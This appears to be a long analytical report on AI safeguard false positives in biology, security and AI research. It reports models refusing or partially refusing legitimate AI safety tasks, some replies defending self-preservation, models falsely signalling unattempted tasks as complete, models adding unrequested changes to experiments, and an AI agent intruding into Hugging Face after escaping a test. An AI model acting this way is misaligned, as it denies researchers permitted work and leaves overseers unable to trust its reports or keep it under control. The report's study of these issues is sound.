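Somebody choosing between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 for legitimate biology would pick Sonnet on the first column and GPT-5.5 on the second.

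The type of prompt probably accounts for most of the gap for GPT-5.5. All of RefusalBench's prompts concern protein design, and most ask for a working method. Only six of BioTIER's 144 benign prompts concern protein engineering. If GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of those six and answered everything else, its overall refusal rate in BioTIER would be 2.4%, close to what Marshall and colleagues measured. GPT-5.5 also refused 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, which are practical too. Most likely, GPT-5.5 answers questions about biology but often refuses to help with practical work.

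The same explanation doesn't work for Kimi K2.6. A model that refused 91.5% of protein engineering prompts would have refused about 3.8% of BioTIER's benign set on its protein engineering prompts alone. The risky prompts provide stronger evidence. The paper's counts imply that Kimi refused only about 19% of them, although many ask for practical help with dangerous pathogens. A model that answers most of BioTIER's risky prompts seems unlikely to refuse to design a binder for a human cancer protein.

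Another possible explanation is the route by which the requests reached the model. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6 and offer it as a service, so different hosts may run it with different filters. Weidener and colleagues reached their models through Anthropic's interface, Amazon's Bedrock and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. A filter at one of those companies could have stopped requests that Kimi would have answered. Neither team tested this by sending the same prompts to Kimi by two routes.

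Blank replies are a third possible explanation for the gap. Kimi reasons at length before it answers, and a reply can come back empty if the reasoning uses up the allowed length. When an answer was empty, BioTIER's graders checked the model's reasoning and could count that as an answer. RefusalBench had no such step, but its judges classified 95% of Kimi's replies to dual-use prompts as explicit refusals and less than 1% as empty or irrelevant. Blank replies could therefore explain the gap only if RefusalBench misclassified them as refusals, for instance because they arrived with a label saying a filter had removed the content.

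Some replies may have been misfiled. The paper defines a refusal in three slightly different ways, and its benign refusal rate for another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement. In a follow-up test, one of the judges labelled 58% of its assigned replies unresponsive, although many were long technical answers, and Weidener and colleagues had to change their definition to correct for this. They have published their data, so reading a few dozen of Kimi's replies would probably show whether they were misfiled. Until somebody does this, the 91.5% figure is a poor basis for any claim about Kimi. Blank replies are a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and BioTIER counts an empty answer with no visible reasoning as a refusal.

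### Whether to refuse a binder against a toxin

The first version of J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, including a refusal to design a binder against enterotoxin A. But the prompts in this tier come with a legitimate research purpose, and a protein that sticks to a toxin can block it, which is how antivenoms work. Wintermute and colleagues include a very similar request among their routine tasks. It asks for short proteins that stick to cobra toxin and comes from published work related to antivenom. A product that refuses both requests gains a point in one benchmark and loses one in the other.

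Reclassifying prompts can change J substantially. Nine of RefusalBench's 47 dual-use prompts ask for binders, and Opus 4.5 refused all nine. If a panel of experts judged them legitimate, its refusal rate on benign prompts would rise from 33% of 47 to 44% of 56, and its J would fall from 0.67 to 0.56. For Opus 4.7, J would fall from 0.23 to 0.20. Weidener and colleagues did not ask experts which refusals were warranted, but they list this as future work. Their tiers follow official lists of organisms and toxins, which are based on how dangerous the target is, not on what the user wants to do to it.

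One argument for refusing anyway is that studying how a binder attaches to a toxin could also help someone alter the toxin so that existing treatments no longer bind to it. A developer might accept that risk if its product could reliably tell neutralising a toxin from redesigning one, and block both if it couldn't.

LatchBio recently ran BioSecBench-Refusal on Grok 4.6 and found that it answered tasks about neutralising toxins and refused tasks about redesigning them, which suggests that a product can tell the two apart. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than a filter. Earlier models had shown only slight signs of making this kind of distinction. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when the agents simply received the task.

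Of the models LatchBio had tested, only Grok 4.6 both refused more than half of the red-team tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. The company's account gives no exact rates, so Grok 4.6 could still refuse nearly half of the routine tasks.

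## Security work, session context and account flags

A biology filter can check a request's target against official lists of dangerous toxins and pathogens. RefusalBench could therefore keep a design task fixed and swap a human protein for a toxin. Computer security has no such list, and the same hospital server can be the target of both defensive and offensive work.

Suppose an engineer who runs an online shop suspects that its search box passes whatever customers type straight to the database. The engineer finds the line of code responsible and proves the flaw by typing something that brings up a private record. The engineer then changes the line and types the same thing again to confirm the fix. An attacker would also find the flaw and prove it, and would act differently only afterwards, by copying the customer records instead of fixing the code.

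A user's claim to own the code doesn't show that a request is defensive, because an attacker can make the same claim. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could lead to a responsible patch or to an attack. Defenders also need proof that a suspected flaw can be exploited, so that they know which flaws matter. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a product engineer's need to know whether published attack code could be adapted to work against the engineer's own service.

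### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide security tasks

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four groups and responds differently to each: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives examples of the first two, which its classifiers block. Prohibited use, which has almost no defensive purpose, includes writing ransomware and copying data out of a network in bulk. High-risk dual use includes exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, and Anthropic lifts those blocks only for professionals it has verified. Requests in the other two groups should normally get through, but Anthropic set Fable 5's safety margin wide enough to catch some of both.

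The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that every user of its general models can review code for security, patch known problems, sort through alerts, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and work out how somebody might attack a system. Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works. In the shop example, the engineer could therefore use Claude to find and fix the flaw, but a classifier might interrupt an attempt to prove that the flaw could be exploited.

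OpenAI relies less on a published list of tasks. It trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and uses classifiers to check everything else for signs of suspicious activity. The dual-use techniques it names include penetration testing (an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses), large-scale scanning and malware analysis. A penetration tester can't predict from this description which requests will get through.

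Anthropic and OpenAI also define false positives differently. If Claude stops an honest tester from validating an exploit, the block is correct by Anthropic's definition but a false positive by OpenAI's.

Some of OpenAI's blocks are also a precaution against what the model might be capable of. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

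### When earlier text keeps triggering the filter

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between messages, so a program such as Claude Code resends the earlier text with each new message. A classifier that checks the whole conversation therefore processes the same alarming passage on every turn, and can block even a harmless message such as "thanks, now run the tests".

In April 2026, Tim Becker tried to resume several Claude Code sessions in which he had been developing exploits, and got the same error in all of them. PiunikaWeb reported that a simple follow-up could fail if the filter flagged anything earlier in the conversation, and that researchers then had to restart the session from scratch. Anthropic acknowledged on its help page at the time that its new protections might flag legitimate defensive work, and offered a form for requesting an exemption.

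An invented example shows how much blocking the rest of a session can multiply a small error rate. Suppose each message in a harmless 100-message session has a 0.5% chance of adding text that triggers the classifier. If a trigger blocked only the message that caused it, the user would lose half a message per session on average. If it blocks every later message too, the chance that message k is blocked is 1 − 0.995ᵏ. Adding this up over the session gives an average of about 22 blocked messages. Users would give up before sending that many blocked messages, but about 39% of sessions would still be cut off before they finished.

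A restart also costs money, because the user pays for the model to read the same files again. yurukusa (2026), who maintains a free set of add-ons for Claude Code, thinks users have a defensible case for a refund when a false positive forces a restart. yurukusa also describes auditing your own systems and loading software onto your own circuit boards as ordinary engineering that the classifier can't reliably distinguish from abuse.

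Users often can't tell why a message was blocked, because earlier text can cause a new block. A complaint that quotes only the last message may leave out the passage that triggered the classifier, which might be from an hour earlier.

### Agents stopped partway through a job

An agent may trigger moderation with text the user has never seen. A coding agent opens files, runs commands and reads the results, all of which become part of the conversation. PiunikaWeb also describes a bug report of 5 April 2026 about Claude Code agents that failed when they encountered security-related content in the code they were working on. A developer known as Theo found that Claude Code returned an error when he asked it to analyse its own source code.

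Work unrelated to security can also be blocked. In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a user of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, described asking Claude Opus 4.7 to repair files saved in the wrong text encoding. The agent found more than 160 and labelled them "CRITICAL" to fix. As it began the repairs, it was blocked for violating Anthropic's usage policy. The label may have made the job look like an attack, but the error message did not identify a cause.

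A block at this point can cause more trouble than a refusal at the start. If the agent has already converted 40 of the 160 files, the project is left in two encodings and the user has to find out which files are which. Long jobs also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. An agent that takes 300 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would fail to finish about one job in four.

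techtipsy complained in November 2026 that Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's product, one that needed only a one-line fix, and that a safeguard had then stopped the session. The engineer objected to being told about a flaw by a tool that would not go on helping to secure the product.

Fable 5's fallback may let a job continue at lower quality instead of stopping it. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that during his first tests Fable 5 automatically sent routine defensive tasks to Opus 4.8, including incident response, detection and basic forensics. CSO cautioned that, if wider testing confirmed this, the classifiers might be flagging security work in general instead of separating harmless from malicious work.

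### An account flag in Codex

When the classifiers around GPT-5.3-Codex detected suspicious activity in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, OpenAI sent the user's requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker security skills. This restriction applied to more than one conversation. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes it as the last stage of moderation. The model itself refuses clearly malicious requests and handles clearly harmless ones as usual, while a classifier judges the ambiguous ones and sends those that look high-risk to GPT-5.2.

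Vaughan traces a single request, but OpenAI's guide describes checks on whole accounts. Users whose accounts were affected could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining Trusted Access, OpenAI's scheme for verified users. Before joining, a developer who had triggered the system while testing a log-in page could get the older model even for a spreadsheet script.

If a developer sends 200 requests a day and one looks suspicious, a request-level check diverts only that request, while an account-level check can divert every request that follows. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could be true even if it sent all of a few users' requests to the older model.

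Some of those users may not have known that their requests were rerouted, because at first only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice, although the model's name also appeared in request logs. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days and asked users to report mistaken rerouting through a feedback command. It also planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, because Trusted Access would not suit everyone.

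Account-level checks exist because an attacker can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, and a request-level check would miss the pattern. But a professional security tester's requests can form the same pattern.

OpenAI still restricts accounts in its programming interface. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models including GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, a capability level above "High". If an organisation's suspicious activity passes a set threshold, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw its access, and an organisation that can't wait for the seven-day period to end has to contact support.

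The restriction's reach depends partly on how the organisation has set up its software. If a company gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole company may lose access. If that company sells a security product built on the model, one customer's activity could cut off all the others. OpenAI also checks individual requests from organisations whose data it does not store, and these checks can produce an error partway through a response.

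Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a blocked request "does not by itself indicate a violation". If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or close the account.

### What complaints can show

Complaints about Claude's filters rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Users filed more than 30 reports that month about Claude Code blocking apparently harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which draws on reporting by The Register. The reports involved Russian-language prompts, teaching material for a security laboratory and work on the structure of biological molecules. Some users said Claude ignored exemptions Anthropic had granted them. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor told a customer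 that the new model had "noticeably stricter filters than 4.6" and that it was seeing many false positives on legitimate code.

Thirty reports aren't enough to estimate how many users were blocked, because the share of blocked users who file reports is unknown. Suppose a million people used the tool that month. If one blocked user in ten filed a report, the filters affected 300 people, or 0.03%. If only one in 1,000 did, they affected 30,000, or 3%. The rise in reports since October 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the number of people using Claude Code may have risen too.

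In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes one blocked request, a question to Claude Code about interesting patterns in new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share changes to their code. Attackers can abuse these scripts, so Claude Code may have blocked the question as dual-use work rather than misread it.

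A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use security work but not for prohibited tasks such as writing ransomware. Helton reports that Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware. Anthropic had loosened the safeguards by that point, so the two results came under different settings. Still, they suggest that the number of harmless requests a system blocks is a poor indicator of how well it stops harmful ones.

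Users have made similar complaints about newer models. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported that users had found Opus 5.5 blocking reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates. Both malware analysts and people who copy games do this every day, so the new limits on cloning may account for some of the blocks.

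### Measured rates for security work

The best figure for how often AI models refuse real defensive requests is 12.2%, from the competition study, but its models date from 2024. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of a newer model, found no blocks on 15 exam questions about computer security. With so few questions, the true block rate for questions of that type could still be as high as 18%. Fable 5 may have answered the exam questions but diverted Lee's tasks because his tasks involved doing security work, not just answering questions about it.

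Anthropic's launch figure, fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, is little help in estimating how often Fable 5 interrupts security work. If 2% of sessions involved security work, Fable 5 could have interrupted every one of them and the overall rate could still have been under 5%.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A safeguard that blocked all security work would produce the same result.

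Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at security tasks. The classifier may have improved enough to offset the wider margin. The false positive comparison may also look better because the card counts a block as a false positive only if it affects a use "the classifier is not intended to block", and a block inside the margin is arguably intended.

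Security teams could produce better figures themselves. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises them to audit how often their AI models refuse work. A team that recorded every request and had an analyst judge the blocked ones would know its false positive rate and how much of it came from malware analysis or incident response.

### Whether blocks burden defenders more than attackers

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records, which were full of real attack commands, to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large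 part of that work".

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials were sent outside the company. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how long. Talos argues that most organisations lack the hardware and staff that let Hugging Face change models quickly.

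Talos says the incident illustrates a "safety penalty" that affects only defenders, because attackers can download models with few restrictions or strip the safety training from others. It adds that state-backed hackers banned by AI companies moved to such models. Becker had similarly argued in April that a sophisticated attacker would not reveal an unknown flaw to Anthropic by asking Claude to exploit it.

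The Hugging Face case is strong evidence for half of this argument, because it shows that a safeguard delayed defenders during a real attack. It does not show attackers avoiding safeguards by using open-weight models, because OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion. According to Talos, an unreleased model escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed its safeguards. An outside criminal could not have obtained that model.

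Talos' point about state-backed hackers can also support banning them. If companies had to ban these hackers, the hackers had been using commercial models, which must have offered something they wanted. A ban that pushes an attacker towards a weaker model does some good, but how much depends on how much weaker that model is.

Talos and Anthropic disagree about that. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It argues that these abilities make the model unusually attractive to criminals, and that Fable 5's safeguards keep the abilities from them. Anthropic's account is evidence of what misuse could achieve, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the blocks have prevented.

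Both sides have an interest in the answer. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, and Cisco sells security products, while Anthropic has to justify restrictions that annoy its customers. Hugging Face nevertheless said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats*, IBM engineer Jeff Crume treats safeguards as part of the job, even though they may slow a model down.

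Governments can impose a similar burden by restricting a whole model. Dozens of security leaders warned that the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the action set a precedent against American models doing defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). That complaint concerned government policy, so it isn't evidence of how often classifiers make mistakes.

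As in biology, the case for a block depends on whether an unrestricted model can do the same task. GLM-5.2 could analyse Hugging Face's attack records, so attackers could get the same analysis elsewhere when Fable 5 blocked it. They also have little use for a reconstruction of an attack that has already happened. But if Anthropic is right about Mythos 5, no open-weight model yet matches it at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software, so blocking that work hinders attackers as well as legitimate users.

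## Blocks on AI research and AI safety work

AI safety researchers study how AI systems misbehave and how people misuse them, so much of their material looks like misuse. A team that tests whether a chatbot will help with cyberattacks needs a file of requests for cyberattacks. When a researcher asks a coding agent to remove duplicates from that file, the agent reads every request in it, and a classifier that checks the whole conversation may treat those requests as the researcher's own.

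Other experiments need a model that behaves badly. To test a lie detector, a researcher may train a small model to lie, and a request for help with that is, on its face, a request to make an AI system deceptive. Safety researchers also train models with much the same code as commercial developers, so their requests can fall under Anthropic's restriction on building frontier language models.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which Claude models refused to help staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One researcher asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing test scenarios. The model refused because, it said, the research involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. Another researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models under test would report that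 they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

The first refusal was a misreading, because formatting text is harmless whatever the text describes. The second is harder to classify, because the researcher did want to mislead a model.

### Fable 5's hidden limit

Fable 5's safeguards for biology, security and distillation notified users when they passed a request to a weaker model, but at launch the safeguard for frontier AI development gave no notice. This safeguard covered requests about pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a language model's first and largest round of training), infrastructure for training across many chips, and AI chip design.

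Fable 5 still answered these requests, but less well than it could. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's list of three methods it could use: altering the user's prompt, applying steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning only a small number of the model's parameters. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's expectation of "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended loss of ability. Anthropic also reported that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

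Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* infers that the company was mainly worried about rivals in China. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

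Researchers began to protest within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

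Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests in the Claude apps would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. By 11 June Anthropic had revised the system card, which no longer gives the 0.03% estimate and says only that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research".

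Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. In September, Anthropic was still blocking some AI research and development requests to Fable 5.1, and when it tested the model, the blocked requests went to Opus 5 instead.

### Why a hidden limit can be narrower

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because it could aim one more narrowly and launch it quickly "with very few false positives". It said a visible safeguard takes longer because users can probe it, so it has to be robust.

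Suppose a rival developer asks for help training a model on 10,000 chips. With a hidden limit, the developer gets an answer every time and cannot easily tell whether rewording the request has helped. If a notice appears instead, the developer can keep rewording the request until the notice goes away. To prevent this, Anthropic has to block similar wordings too, including many that people use when they train small models. The spokesperson therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

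A hidden limit on frontier AI work may be hard to confine to that work. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 silently degrades its own performance on frontier AI work* points out that a pretraining pipeline consists of ordinary parts, such as data-loading code, that look much the same in a frontier project and in a small company's product. Outsiders also could not check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, because the people affected would not have known they were affected.

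According to the same post, users cannot detect a silent false positive, so nobody reports it and the developer gets no corrections. WinBuzzer (2026) adds that hidden degradation could distort researchers' evaluations.

In an example with mostly invented numbers, a hidden limit makes about a ninetieth as many mistakes as a visible one but wastes slightly more of users' time. Out of a million requests, the hidden limit weakens the responses to 300 (Anthropic's figure of 0.03%). Of these, 270 come from the developers it is meant to stop and 30 are mistakes. The visible limit catches the same 270 but has to flag 3,000 requests to do so, which makes 2,730 mistakes. If each visible mistake takes ten minutes of a user's time, the total is 455 hours. If each hidden mistake takes two working days, because the user looks for a fault that isn't there, the total is 480 hours.

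Weakening answers without telling users also takes time from people whose answers are never weakened. If 20,000 of the million requests concern AI development and users spend an extra minute checking each answer, that adds about 330 hours. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a given research group probably had no weakened answers but might have had many. The group had no way to find out whether it was affected.

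Lambert's objection was partly about trust. He had asked why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did in other fields. When the company adopted one, he credited it with changing quickly but wrote that this did not fully restore trust.

### How often models refuse safety research

UK AISI ran the most detailed tests. Souly and colleagues placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Another language model played the user and generated the results of the assistant's commands. Each task combined a goal, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, with a method, such as writing training data. They also varied whether the assistant was working on itself or a different model, and whether a user was present.

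Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety tasks. Opus 4.1 refused far fewer, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The goal of the research affected refusals most, and the two models that refused often were much more willing to help with general goals, such as better maths. Whether they were working on themselves made no overall difference.

Some replies defended the behaviour the research was meant to reduce, for example by calling self-preservation valid in certain circumstances. Others objected to an AI system taking part in its own training, or asked for human approval before changing a model in public use. Asking for approval is a sensible precaution at a real company, so some of these refusals may not have been false positives.

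The refusal rate also depends on how the tester counts. Souly and colleagues let the model playing the user go back and try a different approach after a refusal, and they calculated the rate in three ways. If an assistant refuses twice and agrees on the third attempt, the refusal rate for that job is 0% counting only the last attempt, 67% averaged over all attempts, and 100% counting any refusal.

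Later models refused less often. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. But UK AISI also reported partial refusals when it tested Mythos 5 before release, and Anthropic published this finding in the model's system card.

| Model | Safety research cases partially refused |
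|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7.2% |

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview have refusal rates of nearly zero in the earlier account and about 15–18% in the later one. The rates most likely differ because the earlier account counted only outright refusals, although UK AISI had also changed its methods to make the scenarios more realistic. A researcher could find that a model almost never refuses a job but leaves part of it undone in about one case in six.

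These rates do not estimate how often safety researchers are blocked in practice. Souly and colleagues designed their safety tasks around subjects that had produced unusual behaviour in earlier versions of the models. The model playing the user sometimes made a harmless task more objectionable, for instance by turning a maths project into one that did pupils' homework for them. All the models in the later tests could also distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

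Anthropic's own test uses single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety purpose. Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model the company had tested, and Fable 5's was only slightly higher. This suggests Fable 5's classifiers rarely block such short requests, but a short request is less likely to trigger them than a long session with a file of harmful prompts.

A model can also agree to build an experiment but change its design. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked five models to build experiments that might harm other AI models, if AI models can be harmed at all. When the experiment gave the subject impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 added a way for the subject to leave in 29% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%, all without being asked. Letting the subject leave changes the results of a study on how a model copes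 with repeated failure.

Cassel and colleagues found no covert tampering, so a researcher who read the code could find and remove the exit. The models added protections less often when the experiment had a clearer safety purpose. They added them in 3% of cases when the experiment measured reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task), compared with 43% when the user was only curious to watch a model spiral.

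The evidence on safety research is limited. Most of the figures concern Claude models in artificial scenarios. The reports of refusals in everyday work are anecdotal, and Souly and colleagues themselves call these refusals rare. As in security, teams could get better figures by logging their own requests.

### How a fallback distorts a benchmark

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests AI models on 89 command-line programming tasks. Anthropic ran each task five times per model. Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but in 93 of its 445 trials (20.9%), a safeguard interrupted it and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

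A researcher who tests Anthropic's new model through Fable 5 without noticing the fallbacks would measure an improvement of 1.6 percentage points over Opus 4.8. The improvement without fallbacks is 5.3 points, based on the Mythos 5 score, so the researcher would miss about 70% of it.

Knowing only the share of fallbacks is not enough to correct the score. If q is the share of trials that fall back, a the new model's score and b the weaker model's, the expected result is:

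score = (1 − q) × a + q × b

With Anthropic's figures, this gives 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%, 2.6 points above Fable 5's actual score. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or it may have struggled to take over halfway through. With 445 trials, the gap could also be due to chance.

A researcher can identify the affected trials by recording, for each one, which model wrote each reply, any refusal and its category, and any fallback. Anthropic's API returns a refusal category and, if the developer has turned on automatic fallback, shows the switch in the response. Some other Claude interfaces record a session event. The researcher could then compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 only on tasks that never triggered a safeguard, and report the share of flagged trials separately.

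A log would not have helped under the original hidden limit, because it would have recorded Fable 5 answering every request without refusals or fallbacks. A lower score would have looked like a weakness of the model. Comparing the results with Mythos 5's might have exposed the difference, but only a few Anthropic partners had access to Mythos 5.

Fallbacks can distort safety results as well as capability scores. When Anthropic tested how readily Fable 5 would cooperate with misuse, more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, so the results partly describe the older model. In a similar test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that fallbacks made several behaviour scores slightly worse because the substitute models behaved less well, and a researcher who missed the switch would attribute that behaviour to Fable 5.1.

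Refusals can make a model look safer than the evidence justifies. Suppose a model sabotages 3 of 100 research tasks and refuses 40. It sabotaged 3% of all tasks but 5% of those it attempted, and nobody knows what it would have done with the other 40. Refusals can also be mistaken for finished work. When Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 worked without a user, they often signalled that a task was complete without having attempted it. A researcher who recorded only the completion signal would count those tasks as done, so researchers also have to check the output.

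## Verified access for experts

Verified access is AI companies' main remedy for experts whose work they block. Anthropic and OpenAI both run verification programmes for computer security and biology. Each programme covers one subject, so no single programme suits researchers whose work spans both. For example, an AI safety researcher might keep one file of harmful prompts about both cyberattacks and pathogens. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would help only with the cyberattack prompts, because it loosens Anthropic's security safeguards for members but not its biology safeguards.

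### From application to approval

The engineer who found a flaw in an online shop's search box and wants to prove that an attacker could exploit it would need Defense Access, the lowest of the Cyber Verification Program's three tiers. The engineer applies through an online portal, as an individual or for the business. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days.

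Anthropic aims to reply to applications within two days. Approval loosens the classifiers only for the account that applied, and in most business products an administrator then has to switch on the looser settings for particular teams. Members normally have to let Anthropic store their conversations to look for misuse. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw their access.

If a classifier still blocks the proof, the engineer can contest the block. According to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that the company Fintable received in September, members should first check that they are using the approved account and that the programme allows the task. They can then send the details through a false positive form, and Anthropic reviews the block.

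Fintable joined when the programme had a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic had announced a wider version in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and in October it introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
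| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence in the higher tiers. A company's own testing team has to name its leader, document the company's security programme, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

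Some tasks stay blocked in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Any request in which the user states a malicious purpose also stays blocked.

### How the programmes differ

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI approves a particular person or service for Daybreak Blue, and the approval covers only one model in one product and workspace. Daybreak Red needs a separate approval, and Daybreak Blue does not include access to the specialist security models.

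In biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biologists. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research tier gives access to newer models for frontier biology and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, presumably because it has checked them less thoroughly.

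| Programme | Who can apply | What opens | What stays blocked | Data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Security work in the approved tier | Prohibited uses, and work reserved for higher tiers | Required, with some exemptions |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted organisations | Mythos 5.2 for biology research | No list on the model's page | 30 days by default |
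| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | No criteria in the developer guide | Daybreak Blue, or Daybreak Red after separate approval | No list in the developer guide | Approval does not include zero retention |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations, and US university labs | Specialist biology models | Customer-facing use, and Research models for Discovery users | Approval does not include zero retention |

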